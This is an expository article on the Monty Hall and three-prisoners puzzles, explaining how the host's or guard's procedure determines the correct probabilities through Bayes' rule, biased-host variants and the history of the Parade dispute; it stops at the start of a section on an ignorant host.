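# The Monty Hall and three-prisoners puzzles: how the way an observation is made fixes the right probabilities

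## The two puzzles and the rule for revising a probability

The Monty Hall problem and the three-prisoners puzzle are probability problems with the same structure. In each, someone who knows a hidden fact reveals part of it, and a person who does not know it has to work out how likely the remaining possibilities now are. Most people quickly answer "one half" to both. Whether they are right depends on the procedure, which the usual wording leaves out. The procedure is the rule by which the host or the guard decides what to reveal in every situation that could arise, including those that did not.

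In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant faces three closed doors. A car is behind one of them and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. The host then opens door 3, shows a goat, and offers to let her switch to door 2. How likely is she to win the car if she switches?

In the three-prisoners puzzle, A, B and C have been sentenced to death, and the governor has pardoned one of them, chosen at random. The guard knows which one. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard names B. How likely is it now that A was pardoned?

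The three-prisoners puzzle is the older of the two. Gardner (1959) described it in *Mathematical Games*, his column for *Scientific American*, as "now making the rounds", so he probably did not invent it. Frederick Mosteller included a gentler version in a 1965 collection of probability problems. *The Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zarebski, 2022) reproduces a wording in which a parole board will release two of the three prisoners. Prisoner A decides not to ask for the name of another prisoner who will be released, because he fears that the answer would cut his own chance from 2/3 to 1/2. In a letter to *The American Statistician* in February 1975, the statistician Steve Selvin moved the problem to the television show *Let's Make a Deal*, with three boxes and a set of car keys in place of doors and goats. His second letter, *On the Monty Hall Problem* (1975), appeared in August and reported an objection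 from the show's host, Monty Hall, that contestants could not exchange their box after the first one opened was empty. The version with doors and goats became famous when Marilyn vos Savant answered a question from a reader, Craig Whitaker, in *Parade* magazine on 9 September 1990. *The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle* (Gill, 2010) reprints her wording. She received thousands of letters protesting her answer that switching wins with probability 2/3.

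Vos Savant's question describes what the host did on one occasion. Mueser and Granberg (1999), in *The Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited*, list what a reader has to add before the question has an answer: whether the host had to open a door, whether he would have avoided the car, and how he chose between the two unpicked doors if both hid goats. The usual wording also doesn't say that the car is equally likely to be behind each door. Selvin credits a correspondent, Benjamin King, with pointing out in 1975, the year the game-show version appeared, that nobody can solve the problem without assumptions about Hall's behaviour.

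Gardner specified the problem more carefully. His governor draws a slip of paper from a hat, so the three men start with equal chances. His prisoner A tells the warden what to do in each of the three cases, including flipping a coin if A himself has the pardon. The warden thinks the proposal over for a night and then apparently follows it. Mueser and Granberg wrote that they had not found any published version that fully specified the warden's procedure, but Gardner's column does, or very nearly does. Later tellings mostly dropped Gardner's details.

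### Prior, likelihood and posterior

*Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl* (Rosenthal, 2008) has an example that introduces the tools for revising a probability. Either Alice or Betty is in the shower, and the two are equally likely. Alice always sings in the shower, and Betty sings a quarter of the time. If a listener outside the door hears singing, how likely is it that Alice is in the shower?

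The prior is the probability of each sister before anyone hears anything, which is 1/2. The likelihoods are the probabilities of singing if the sister is Alice (1) and if she is Betty (1/4). A likelihood is the probability of the observation if a given possibility is true. The listener at the door wants the reverse, the posterior, which is the probability of each possibility given the observation.

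The posterior probabilities are easiest to find by counting mornings. Out of eight typical mornings, Alice is in the shower on four and sings on all four. Betty is in the shower on the other four and sings on one. Alice is therefore the singer on four of the five mornings with singing, so the posterior is 4/5 for Alice and 1/5 for Betty. The ratio of the posteriors, 4 to 1, is the same as the ratio of the likelihoods.

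Rosenthal calls this the Proportionality Principle: if several possibilities are equally likely beforehand, then after an observation their probabilities are proportional to their likelihoods. It is a special case of Bayes' rule. Alvarado (2024), in *What's So Hard about the Monty Hall Problem?*, writes the rule for a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E as

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E).

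The right side of the rule contains the prior, the likelihood and the overall probability of the evidence. The overall probability is the same for every hypothesis, so it only scales the posteriors to add up to 1. The posterior is therefore proportional to the prior times the likelihood. When the priors are equal, it is proportional to the likelihood alone.

When the priors are unequal, they don't cancel out of the calculation. Suppose Betty takes two showers for every one of Alice's, so the priors are 1/3 for Alice and 2/3 for Betty. The products are 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 and 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, and the posterior for Alice falls to 2/3. Gill prefers to state the rule in odds: "posterior odds equals prior odds times likelihood ratio." Here the prior odds for Alice are 1 to 2, the likelihood ratio is 4 to 1, and the posterior odds are 2 to 1.

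### The formula for the host and the guard

In the game show, the possibilities are that the car is behind door 1, 2 or 3, and the observation is that the host opens door 3 and shows a goat. Let h1 be the probability of that observation if the car is behind door 1, and h2 its probability if the car is behind door 2. If the car is behind door 3, the host cannot show a goat there, so the observation has probability zero.

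Write p1, p2 and p3 for the priors. Prior times likelihood comes to p1 × h1 for door 1, p2 × h2 for door 2, and nothing for door 3. Dividing by the total, as Mueser and Granberg do in slightly different notation, shows that a contestant who switches to door 2 wins with probability

p2 × h2 / (p1 × h1 + p2 × h2).

If the car is equally likely to be behind each door, the priors cancel and the probability of winning by switching is

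h2 / (h1 + h2).

A contestant who stays with door 1 wins with the remaining probability, h1 / (h1 + h2). Switching is better when h2 is larger than h1 and worse when h2 is smaller.

Suppose, for example, that h1 = 0.2 and h2 = 0.6, and take 300 games in which the contestant picks door 1 and the car is behind each door 100 times. The host opens door 3 on a goat in about 20 of the games with the car behind door 1, in about 60 of those with the car behind door 2, and in none of the rest. A contestant who sees door 3 open on a goat is in one of those 80 games, and the car is behind door 2 in 60 of them, so switching wins with probability 3/4. A host with h1 = 0.1 and h2 = 0.3 would open door 3 half as often, but switching would still win with probability 3/4, because only the ratio of h1 to h2 matters.

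The numbers h1 and h2 need not add up to 1, because they belong to different situations. If the car is behind door 1, the host might open door 2, open door 3 or perhaps do nothing, and the probabilities of these actions add up to 1. The number h1 is one of those probabilities, while h2 is one of a separate set for the case where the car is behind door 2. Pawitan (2020), in *Likelihood-based solution to the Monty Hall puzzle and a related 3-prisoner paradox*, sets this out as a table with a row for each thing the host could do and a column, adding up to 1, for each place the car could be. The contestant has seen what the host did and so uses the probabilities in the row for that action, which need not add up to 1.

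This is also why the puzzle is hard to think about. At least one of the two numbers describes what the host would have done in a situation that never occurred, and the contestant cannot learn it from what she saw. Seeing door 3 open on a goat tells her only that this was possible, which means that p1 × h1 and p2 × h2 are not both zero. The ratio h2 / (h1 + h2) could still have any value from 0 to 1.

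The priors must be the probabilities that hold after the contestant has picked door 1 and before the host acts. Gill makes explicit the usual assumption that the contestant's first pick is independent of where the car is. Under that assumption, picking door 1 does not change the probabilities, so if the car was equally likely to be behind each door at the start, it still is just before the host acts.

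If the starting chances are not equal, the longer formula applies. Suppose the same invented host works with a crew that puts the car behind door 1 half the time and behind each of the other doors a quarter of the time. The products are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, so switching now wins with probability 0.6, down from 0.75.

Pawitan would do without priors. He treats the car's location as simply unknown and advises the contestant to choose the door with the larger likelihood. With equal priors this leads to the same choice as Bayes' rule, but with very unequal priors it may not. If the car is behind door 1 eight times in ten and behind door 2 one time in ten, the invented host's behaviour still favours door 2 by three to one in likelihood, yet switching wins only about 27% of the time. His method therefore suits a contestant who knows nothing about how the crew places the car,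 and it identifies a door to choose without giving the probability of winning.

The prisoners' formula follows the same way. Let gA be the probability that the guard says "B will be executed" if A has the pardon, and gC the probability that he says it if C has the pardon. If B has the pardon, a truthful guard cannot say it. The two puzzles then match item by item, as Pawitan's tables for the host and the guard also show.

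| | Monty Hall | Three prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| The prize | the car | the pardon |
| The contestant's door, or the prisoner who asks | door 1 | A |
| The possibility that the observation excludes | door 3 | B |
| The other remaining possibility | door 2 | C |
| Likelihoods of the observation | h1 and h2 | gA and gC |

With equal priors, the probability that A has the pardon is

gA / (gA + gC),

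and with unequal priors pA, pB and pC it is pA × gA / (pA × gA + pC × gC). The one difference from the game show is in what people ask. The contestant can move to door 2, so her question is usually about the possibility she did not start with, and h2 goes on top. A cannot trade places with C. He wants to know about his own survival, so gA goes on top.

### The argument for one half

Almost everyone who meets the Monty Hall problem reasons as follows. Each of the three doors starts with a 1/3 chance of hiding the car. The host opens one and shows a goat. Nothing distinguishes the two remaining doors, so each now has a 1/2 chance. Gardner's prisoner A argues the same way. Only he and C can still have the pardon, and he takes these two cases to be equally probable, so he concludes that his chance has risen from 1/3 to 1/2.

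Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, call this way of revising a probability naive conditioning. It means striking out the possibilities that the reported fact excludes and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1, without considering the procedure that produced the report. This is natural and often correct.

The formula h2 / (h1 + h2) equals 1/2 only if h1 = h2. Anyone who answers 1/2 is therefore assuming that the host was exactly as likely to open door 3 and show a goat with the car behind door 1 as with the car behind door 2. The argument for 1/2 never mentions this assumption about the host's behaviour. Naive conditioning makes the same assumption when the priors are unequal. It then gives door 2 a probability of p2 / (p1 + p2), and if p1 and p2 are both above zero, that agrees with the longer formula only if h1 = h2.

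Alvarado diagnoses the mistake in much the same way. He says people treat the host's action as independent of where the car is because they assume events are independent until someone shows otherwise. But he states the assumption a little too strongly, setting the two likelihoods, h1 and h2, equal both to each other and to the overall probability that the host opens that door. The second equality cannot hold if the host opens a door only when there is a goat behind it, because the overall probability also includes the games where the car is behind that door and he leaves it shut. The argument for 1/2 requires only that h1 and h2 be equal.

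Lo Bello (1991), in *Ask Marilyn*, a note in *The Mathematical Gazette*, traced the error of vos Savant's critics to their choice of observation. They had used the event that there is a goat behind door 3. That event is certain whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, so both likelihoods are 1 and the posterior is 1/2. But the contestant saw the host open door 3 and show a goat, which is a more specific event. In the 300 games with the invented host, door 3 hides a goat in 200, and in those 200 the car is behind door 1 as often as behind door 2. The host opens door 3 in only 80 of the 200, and in those 80 the car is not split evenly between the two doors.

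In the prisoners' puzzle the matching assumption is gA = gC, and Grünwald and Halpern point out an odd consequence of the reasoning there. Whichever name the guard gave, A would have struck it out and rescaled the remaining probabilities, so his chance of execution would have dropped from 2/3 to 1/2. If he was sure that the guard would name somebody, he could have made the same revision without asking.

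## A host who must show a goat and has no favourite door

The famous answer to the Monty Hall problem, that switching wins with probability 2/3, is correct for the standard host. This host always opens a door that the contestant did not pick, always shows a goat, always offers a switch, and picks at random when both unpicked doors hide goats. In August 1975, Selvin wrote that he had based his own solution on part of this procedure. His host knows which box holds the keys and chooses at random when he could open either of two boxes without revealing the keys.

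The full answer needs six assumptions, and each does its own work in the calculation.

- The crew places the car at random. This makes p1, p2 and p3 equal to 1/3 each, so the priors cancel and only h1 and h2 matter.
- The host must open one of the two doors that the contestant did not pick. Wherever the car is, his chance of opening door 2 and his chance of opening door 3 then add up to 1. He cannot respond to the car's position by doing nothing.
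- The door he opens must have a goat behind it. If the car is behind door 2, he cannot open door 2, and because he has to open something, he opens door 3. So h2 = 1.
- He must offer a switch. The offer is part of what the contestant observes, so strictly each likelihood is the chance that he opens door 3 on a goat and then makes the offer. A host who always makes the offer multiplies both likelihoods by 1.
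- If both unpicked doors hide goats, he picks between them at random. So h1 = 1/2.
- The contestant knows all this. Her knowledge has no effect on how often switching wins, but without it she would have no grounds for putting 1/2 and 1 into the formula.

The list also presupposes that the host knows where the car is, since otherwise he could not be sure of showing a goat. The goat rule matters because it raises h2 to 1. It is not needed to exclude door 3, because a goat there means the car is elsewhere even if the host found the goat by luck.

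### The calculation and the count

With h1 = 1/2 and h2 = 1, a contestant who switches to door 2 wins with probability

h2 / (h1 + h2) = 1 / (1/2 + 1) = 2/3,

and one who stays wins with probability 1/3. Lo Bello gets there through the overall probability that the host opens door 3, which is 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/2. Bayes' rule then gives door 2 a posterior of (1/3 × 1) / (1/2) = 2/3.

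The same result appears in a count of 300 games in which the contestant picks door 1.

| Car behind | Games | Host opens door 2 | Host opens door 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Door 2 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Door 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The host opens door 3 in 150 games, and the car is behind door 2 in 100 of them. He opens door 2 in the other 150, and the car is behind door 3 in 100 of those. Switching therefore wins two times in three, whichever door he opens.

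Naive conditioning keeps the 50 games in which the car was behind door 1 and the host opened door 2, although the contestant can rule them out.

### Why the goat behind door 3 favours door 2

The host's opening door 3 is evidence that the car is behind door 2. If the car is there, he had to open door 3, because the contestant had taken door 1 and opening door 2 would have exposed the car. If the car is behind door 1, he could have opened either of the other doors, and would have opened door 3 half the time. He therefore opens door 3 twice as often when the car is behind door 2 as when it is behind door 1. In the shower example, door 2 corresponds to Alice, who always sings, and door 1 to a sister who sings half the time.

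Alvarado says the host's information lies in these likelihoods, which depend on the choices the host has. He adds that a machine could replace a host bound by such strict rules, so the host's motives don't matter. This is true of the standard host because the procedure already covers every case in which a motive could have influenced him.

When the host opens door 3, the probability that the car is behind door 1 stays at 1/3, because he is equally likely to open door 3 whether the first pick was right or wrong. If the car is behind door 1, he opens door 3 half the time. If the car is behind one of the other two doors, he also opens door 3 half the time, because he opens it when the car is behind door 2 and leaves it shut when the car is behind door 3. The 1/3 probability that door 3 had before he opened it passes to door 2.

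People who understand the rules can also arrive at 1/2 in a second way, by counting the possible outcomes. Suppose the contestant picks door 1. If the car is behind door 1, the host can open door 2 or door 3. If it is behind door 2, he opens door 3, and if it is behind door 3, he opens door 2. Switching wins in two of these four outcomes. Alvarado shows the same mistake in a list that covers all three first picks, where switching wins in six of twelve outcomes.

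The outcomes in these lists are not equally likely, because when the host has a choice, two outcomes split the games that would otherwise go to one. With the contestant on door 1, the two outcomes with the car behind that door account for 50 of the 300 games each, and the others for 100 each. In Alvarado's longer list, each outcome in which the host had a choice has probability 1/18, and each of the others has probability 1/9. Switching wins in six outcomes, each with probability 1/9, so it wins with probability 6/9, or 2/3.

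### The short argument

A much quicker argument gives the same number. The contestant's first pick is right one time in three, and then switching loses. Otherwise she has picked a goat and the host has to show her the other one, so the car must be behind the remaining door and switching wins. Switching therefore wins two times in three. UC San Diego's *Let's Make a Deal*, a page that accompanies an online version of the game, says that in the two winning cases the host is telling the contestant where the car is. According to Gill, Monty Hall himself used this argument in a letter to Selvin, who quoted it with approval in his own second letter.

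It tells us how often a contestant will win if she decides before the game to switch whichever door the host opens. In the table, she wins 200 of the 300 games. The problem as usually posed begins after the host has opened door 3, which happens in only 150 of the 300 games. Gill calls her probability of winning as judged before the game the unconditional probability, and her probability of winning once door 3 is open the conditional probability.

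The two questions rest on different observations. The short argument uses only the fact that the host opened some unpicked door and showed a goat. The standard host does that in every game, so this observation has likelihood 1 wherever the car is, and the probability that the car is behind door 1 stays at 1/3. The contestant makes a more specific observation, that the host opened door 3.

The two probabilities are equal for the standard host, and Gill gives a proof by symmetry that he learned from the mathematician Boris Tsirelson. The procedure treats doors 2 and 3 alike, so switching must win equally often whichever of them the host opens. The average over the two cases is 2/3, so each probability must be 2/3. The proof depends on the host choosing at random, an assumption missing from the short argument, and Rosenthal calls that argument "shaky" partly for this reason. A host who prefers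 one door can make the two probabilities differ.

For the question it answers, the short argument needs fewer assumptions than the calculation with h1 and h2. It doesn't matter how the host chooses between two goats. The crew doesn't have to place the car at random either, as long as the contestant picks her door at random. Even if the car were behind door 1 every night, a contestant who rolled a die to choose her first door would pick it one time in three, and switching would win the other two times.

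Gill points out that Selvin calculated both probabilities in 1975 without remarking on the difference. In his first letter, Selvin counted nine equally likely combinations of where the keys were and which box the contestant picked, and switching won in six. In his second, he calculated the probability that switching wins after the contestant has chosen a particular box and Hall has opened another. Both answers were 2/3, so nothing drew attention to the change of question.

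How vos Savant's readers interpreted the door numbers determines which of the two questions they had to answer. In the *Parade* question, the contestant picks a door, "say No. 1", and the host opens another, "say No. 3". The numbers could be painted on the doors, or they could be names the reader gives the doors after the contestant and the host have acted. Gill (2010), in *The Three Doors Problem...-s*, reports that vos Savant later said she had meant the names, though he finds that her own solutions do not fit either reading consistently. If the numbers are only names, "door 3" just means "the door the host opened", and the short argument answers the question completely.

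Skeptic's *Dice, Mr. Smith, and Monty* proposes a wording that removes the doubt. A player who is about to go on the show is told that in every game the host opens another door with a goat behind it and offers a switch, and is then asked what she should do. No door is open yet, so the short argument applies directly, as long as her first pick has a one-in-three chance of being right.

### A million doors

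Vos Savant's printed answer in *Parade* gave the two probabilities and then an illustration with a million doors. The contestant picks door 1, and the host, who in her words "will always avoid the one with the prize", opens all the others except number 777,777. She expected readers to see at once that they should switch.

By the short argument, the first pick is right one time in a million, so switching wins the other 999,999 times. Door 777,777 looks so suspicious because the host was certain to leave it shut if the car is behind it, but had only a 1-in-999,999 chance of doing so if the car is behind door 1, since he would then have picked at random from 999,999 goat doors. The odds are therefore 999,999 to 1 in favour of door 777,777. With three doors, the same reasoning gives odds of 2 to 1, which are much easier to overlook.

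The illustration depends on a decision about how to enlarge the game. *The Monty Hall problem revisited* (2020) works through two versions with n doors, one in which the host opens all but one of the unpicked doors and one in which he opens a single door. They are the same game when n is 3. In the second version, the first pick keeps its probability of 1/n and the n − 2 other closed doors share the rest, so a switch to any one of them wins with probability

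(n − 1) / (n × (n − 2)).

If the host opens only one of four doors, switching wins with probability 3/8, against 1/4 for staying. With a million doors, switching is still better, but it raises the contestant's chance by only about a millionth of its original size, which is too little to notice. Vos Savant's version is persuasive because her host opens 999,998 doors and avoids the car every time.

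The larger game does help some people. Gill writes that his mother, who had almost no schooling and worked as one of Alan Turing's human computers at Bletchley Park during the war, is the only person he knows who said "switch" immediately. She had thought of a version with 100 doors.

### The dispute in *Parade*

The question in *Parade* described a single game and gave no rule requiring the host to act as he did. The answer printed with it included one rule, that the host always avoids the prize, but only in its million-door example.

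Vos Savant returned to the problem in three more columns, on 2 December 1990 and on 17 February and 7 July 1991. One of her replies set out the short argument as a table of six cases, which Lo Bello reprints. The table gave the results of switching and staying for each of the three places the car could be. Switching won for two of the three places and staying for one.

Tierney (1991) reported in *Behind Monty Hall's Doors*, a front-page article in *The New York Times*, that by July 1991 vos Savant estimated she had received 10,000 letters, nearly 1,000 of them signed with a PhD. Weiner, in *Marilyn is tricked by a game show host*, gives figures from one of her columns, in which 92% of letters from the general public and 65% of letters from universities were against her answer. These figures describe only the people who chose to write, and readers who agreed with her had less reason to write.

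Robert Sachs, a mathematician at George Mason University, gave a typical argument, which relied on naive conditioning. He wrote that once one door is known to be a loser, the probability of each remaining choice becomes 1/2, "neither of which has any reason to be more likely". Sachs later wrote to her again to admit his mistake and resolved to answer everyone who had written to scold him. Tierney reports that many of her academic critics eventually agreed with her, though few sent retractions.

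Vos Savant also asked school classes to play the game and count the results, and Tierney reports that more than 1,000 schools tested her answer. He played it at Monty Hall's dining table, winning four cars in ten rounds by staying and eight in ten by switching. Ten rounds are weak evidence, since even if switching won only half the time, eight or more wins in ten would happen about once in eighteen attempts. Larger trials separate the two answers clearly. UC San Diego calculates that if 999 players all switch, between 636 and 694 should win in 95% of trials, while a probability of 1/2 would produce about 500 winners. Players of its online game who switched won about two thirds of the time.

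Trials like these test the arithmetic, but not whether the host in the printed question was the standard host. Anyone who runs the game has to decide what the host does, and as Skeptic points out, the people who wrote simulations to support vos Savant built her rules into them. When Hall reread the column after the twenty rounds, he noticed that nothing in it required him to offer a switch, and on the real show he usually had not offered one. Gardner and the statistician Persi Diaconis told Tierney that they had noticed the same omission. Diaconis held that, strictly, nobody could answer the question without knowing the host's motivation. Weiner had made a similar objection in a letter to vos Savant, accepting her mathematics and objecting only that she had assumed, without saying so, that every contestant gets the offer.

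She later stated the rules herself. In the February 1991 column she specified that the host always opens a losing door and always offers a switch, and added, "Anything else is a different question." In a reply in *The American Statistician* the same year, which Mueser and Granberg quote, she described the host as "an agent of chance who always opens a losing door". The phrase "agent of chance" suggests that the host picks at random when he has two goats to choose from, though she didn't quite say so.

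Vos Savant conceded to Tierney that the wording was ambiguous, but denied that this excused her critics, who "never got beyond their first mistaken impression". In *The Power of Logical Thinking* (1996) she wrote that she had read nearly three thousand of the letters. She reported that virtually all the critics had understood the game she intended, that nearly every one insisted the chances were even simply because two doors remained, and that very few had raised the ambiguity.

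Skeptic takes the opposite view, that much of the opposition arose because the question was too vague. Vos Savant was a party to the dispute, and we cannot tell from a letter that gives only the answer 1/2 which host its writer had imagined. Still, the evidence from the dispute mostly supports her. Sachs argued from the two remaining doors without mentioning the host's rules, and when he changed his mind he admitted an error rather than blaming the wording. Tierney found that criticism continued after several columns in vos Savant's defence. The ambiguity would not have made the critics right in any case. A reader who thought the procedure was unknown should have replied, as Diaconis and Weiner did, that the question had no definite answer, but the critics answered 1/2. Letters to a magazine are not enough to establish how common each mistake was. Psychologists have since tested this by telling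 people the rules before asking the question.

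## A host who prefers one door

Suppose the host follows the standard rules except that he need not choose at random between two goats. When the car is behind door 1, he opens door 3 with probability q and door 2 with probability 1 − q. The contestant knows q. The standard host has q = 1/2, and a host who likes to stand near door 3 might have q close to 1.

If he opens door 3, then h1 = q. With the car behind door 2 he still has no choice, so h2 = 1. Putting these into h2 / (h1 + h2), a contestant who switches to door 2 wins with probability

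1 / (1 + q).

If he opens door 2 instead, the car is behind door 1 or door 3. He opens door 2 with probability 1 − q if the car is behind door 1, and with certainty if it is behind door 3. Switching to door 3 therefore wins with probability

1 / ((1 − q) + 1) = 1 / (2 − q).

Suppose q = 3/4 and the car is behind each door in 100 of 300 games. When the car is behind door 1, the host opens door 3 in 75 games and door 2 in 25. When it is behind door 2 he always opens door 3, and when it is behind door 3 he always opens door 2. So he opens door 3 in 175 games (7/12 of the total), and switching wins 100 of those 175, or 4/7. He opens door 2 in the other 125 games (5/12 of the total), and switching wins 100 of those 125, or 4/5. A contestant who always switches wins 200 of the 300 games.

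That total is 2/3 for every value of q. The host opens door 3 with probability (1 + q)/3 and door 2 with probability (2 − q)/3, so the average over the two doors is

(1 + q)/3 × 1/(1 + q) + (2 − q)/3 × 1/(2 − q) = 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

| q | How often he opens door 3 | Switching wins after door 3 | Switching wins after door 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 5/12 | 4/5 | 4/7 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
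| 3/4 | 7/12 | 4/7 | 4/5 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The host's preference does not change the average chance of winning by switching, because it matters only when the car is behind door 1, and a contestant who switches loses all of those games anyway. Coutinho, Massad and Oliveira (2019) point out in *Monty Hall Problem Revisited Once More* that the preference affects only which goat she takes home.

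They conclude that the host's bias becomes irrelevant over a long series of games. This is true of the total number of wins, but only because the total combines the results for both doors. A player who always switched and kept a separate tally for each door the host opened would see the win rates approach 4/7 and 4/5. The school classes that tested vos Savant's answer would have found that switching won about 2/3 of the time even if the child playing the host had always opened the nearest door he could.

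### Monty Crawl

Rosenthal describes an extreme case that he calls Monty Crawl, in which the host is so tired that he crawls only to the lowest-numbered door he is allowed to open. If the contestant has picked door 1, the host opens door 2 unless the car is there, so q = 0. If he opens door 3, the car must be behind door 2. If he opens door 2, the car is equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 3.

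The host opens door 3 in one game out of three, and switching then always wins. In the other games he opens the door he prefers, and switching wins half the time. Averaged over all games, switching wins with probability 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, but once the contestant sees which door is open, the right probability is either 1 or 1/2.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons*, by Fallis and Lewis, describes the opposite case. The latch on door 2 is stiff, and "Lazy Monty" opens that door only when he has to, so q = 1. If he opens door 3, the contestant is equally likely to win by switching or staying. Naive conditioning happens to give the right answer here, because the host was certain to open door 3 whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2. If he opens door 2 instead, switching is certain to win.

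The contestant generally learns little when the host opens his favourite door, because he would probably have opened it anyway, but if he opens the other one, she has reason to suspect that he had no choice.

### Can the first door's probability change?

A popular explanation of the standard answer is that the contestant knew in advance that the host would show her a goat, so seeing him do it tells her nothing about door 1, which keeps its probability of 1/3 and leaves 2/3 for door 2. Fallis and Lewis found this explanation in the work of many mathematicians and philosophers, including Gardner, and in a 2009 piece by Rosenthal, who gave it without reservation although he had earlier called it "shaky".

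Hosts who prefer one door provide a test of the explanation. After the host opens door 3, the probability that the car is behind door 1 is q / (1 + q). After he opens door 2, it is (1 − q) / (2 − q). With q = 3/4 these probabilities are 3/7 and 1/5, and in Monty Crawl they are 0 and 1/2. They equal 1/3 only if q = 1/2. But all of these hosts are certain to show a goat, and the contestant knows it. The explanation starts from these facts, but its conclusion that the probability is 1/3 is true only for a host with no preference.

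The argument is wrong because it leaves out which door she saw him open. Suppose her eyes are shut and she only hears him open a door. She has learned nothing about door 1, so its probability is still 1/3. When she opens her eyes and sees which door he opened, that probability can change, because he prefers one door to the other.

Gill (2011), in *The Monty Hall Problem*, uses odds for this last step. Before she looks, the odds that the car is behind door 1 are 1 to 2. If the car is there, the host has opened door 3 with probability q. If not, it is equally likely to be behind door 2 or door 3, so he has opened door 3 with probability 1/2. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 2 by the likelihood ratio of q to 1/2 gives q to 1, which equals the original odds only if q = 1/2.

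Her certainty about the goat guarantees only that her probabilities for door 1 in the two possible cases, weighted by how likely each case is, average 1/3. Neither probability has to equal 1/3. With q = 3/4, they are 3/7 and 1/5, and the average is 7/12 × 3/7 + 5/12 × 1/5 = 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3.

Fallis and Lewis compare this to betting on a boxer. The champion wins the great majority of his fights but almost always loses when he is ill. Someone who has to bet before the medical examination should back him, but anyone who has heard that he failed it should not, however good his overall record.

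### Switching is never worse

The host's preference changes the contestant's chances but not what she should do. Because q lies between 0 and 1, both 1 / (1 + q) and 1 / (2 − q) are at least 1/2, so switching is never worse than staying. Gill concludes that no strategy can beat always switching, including one that switches after one door and stays after the other. Whichever door the host opens, staying wins with probability at most 1/2.

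Gill also gives a proof without formulas, which he learned from a Wikipedia editor. Suppose the host settles his choice between two goats before the game by tossing a biased coin, and lets the contestant see the result. The extra information can't hurt her. He then opens door 3. If he had settled on door 3, he would have opened it whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2, so the odds are even and she may as well switch. If he had settled on door 2, the car must be behind door 2 and she should certainly switch. Since she should switch in both cases, she should also switch without seeing the toss.

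The exact value of q would matter if the host charged for switching. Suppose the fee is a fifth of the car's value. With the standard host, switching raises the contestant's chance of winning by 1/3, so the fee is worth paying on average. With q = 3/4 and door 3 open, switching raises her chance from 3/7 to 4/7. That gain of 1/7 is worth less than the fee, so she should not switch.

All this depends on the crew placing the car at random. Fallis and Lewis give an example in which the host has no preference but the car is behind doors 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/3, 2/15 and 8/15. If the contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 3, the products of prior and likelihood are 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/30 for door 1 and 2/15 × 1 = 4/30 for door 2, so switching wins with probability only 4/9. A contestant who always picked door 1 and switched would still win two games in three, because her first pick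 is right one time in three.

### The dispute over the short argument

Morgan, Chaganty and colleagues (1991) introduced the preference q to the literature in *Let's Make a Deal: The Player's Dilemma*, published in *The American Statistician* while vos Savant's readers were still arguing. They assumed that the car was equally likely to be behind each door, let the host have any preference, and derived 1 / (1 + q). Because they took the *Parade* question to be about a contestant who has already seen door 3 open, which the short argument does not address, they called vos Savant's solution "false". They accepted that argument for a contestant who must decide before the host opens a door.

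The mathematician Leonard Gillman made the same distinction in *The Car and the Goats* (1992). The contestant decides whether to switch after the host opens a door in game I, and before the host opens one in game II. Gillman said that vos Savant had solved game II.

Coutinho and colleagues find this unfair to her because they think she plainly meant game I with an unbiased host, for whom 2/3 is correct. Her later description of the host as an "agent of chance" supports them. But Gillman and the four statisticians still have a point about her reasoning, which did not establish 2/3 for a contestant who has seen which door the host opened. Her table of six cases would be exactly the same for Monty Crawl, where such a contestant would always be wrong to put the chance of winning by switching at 2/3.

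William Bell replied to the article in 1992 that the two questions have the same answer by symmetry, and thought it a matter of taste whether to mention this. He was right about the mathematics, and his opponents, Morgan and colleagues, already knew it, since Gill found the symmetry proof in a rejoinder they published in 1991. Fallis and Lewis offer a very similar repair of the short argument and write that they know of nobody else who has put it forward explicitly. But mentioning symmetry is more than a matter of taste, because the symmetry argument fails when the host prefers one door.

 

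Vos Savant complained that her critics had altered her wording. Hogbin's *Morgan Criticism* sets the two versions side by side and shows that she was right. The version that Morgan and colleagues printed as a quotation omits the word "say" before both door numbers. Hogbin is a partisan who later co-wrote the letter correcting Morgan and colleagues' treatment of an unknown q, but anyone can check the comparison. Without "say", the door numbers refer to particular doors instead of serving as examples, which makes the critics' reading look like the only possible one.

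The complaint does not affect their formula. Even if the numbers are only examples, a contestant on the stage sees a particular door open, and if she knows that the host has a favourite, she should use that knowledge. The host's preference could matter even without numbers. Coutinho and colleagues describe a game with unnumbered boxes on a circular track that turns until the chosen box is at the top. The host can still prefer the box on the left to the one on the right.

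Hogbin also accuses the critics of inconsistency. Morgan and colleagues filled one gap in the *Parade* question by assuming, without saying so clearly, that the car was equally likely to be behind any door, but they declined to assume that the host was equally likely to open either door when both hid goats. Gill describes a show where this would make sense because the crew draws lots to place the car, so nobody can predict where it is, while the host picks a door on the spur of the moment. That is plausible enough, but it adds to the printed question, just as vos Savant's defenders do when they assume the host chooses at random.

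Gill thinks both camps were too attached to computing a probability, when the question asked only whether to switch. To answer that, it is enough to know that switching is never worse than staying. The short argument cannot show this by itself. In the example with unequal chances, always switching wins two games in three, but a contestant who sees door 3 open should stay. The missing assumption is that the car is equally likely to be behind each door. With that assumption, the result of Morgan and colleagues shows that switching is never worse, whatever the host's preference.

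Craig Whitaker, who sent in the question, seems to have had a different issue in mind. In his original letter, part of which appeared in *The American Statistician* in 2010, he compared two cases, one in which Monty knows what is behind the doors and one in which he does not. He had found that switching helps in only one of them and wanted to know what vos Savant thought.

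## A host who opens a door without knowing where the car is

Whitaker was right that switching helps in only one of his two cases. Rosenthal calls his version of the ignorant-host case Monty Fall. After the contestant picks a door, the host slips on a banana peel and accidentally knocks open a different door, which, in Rosenthal's words, "just happens not to contain the car".

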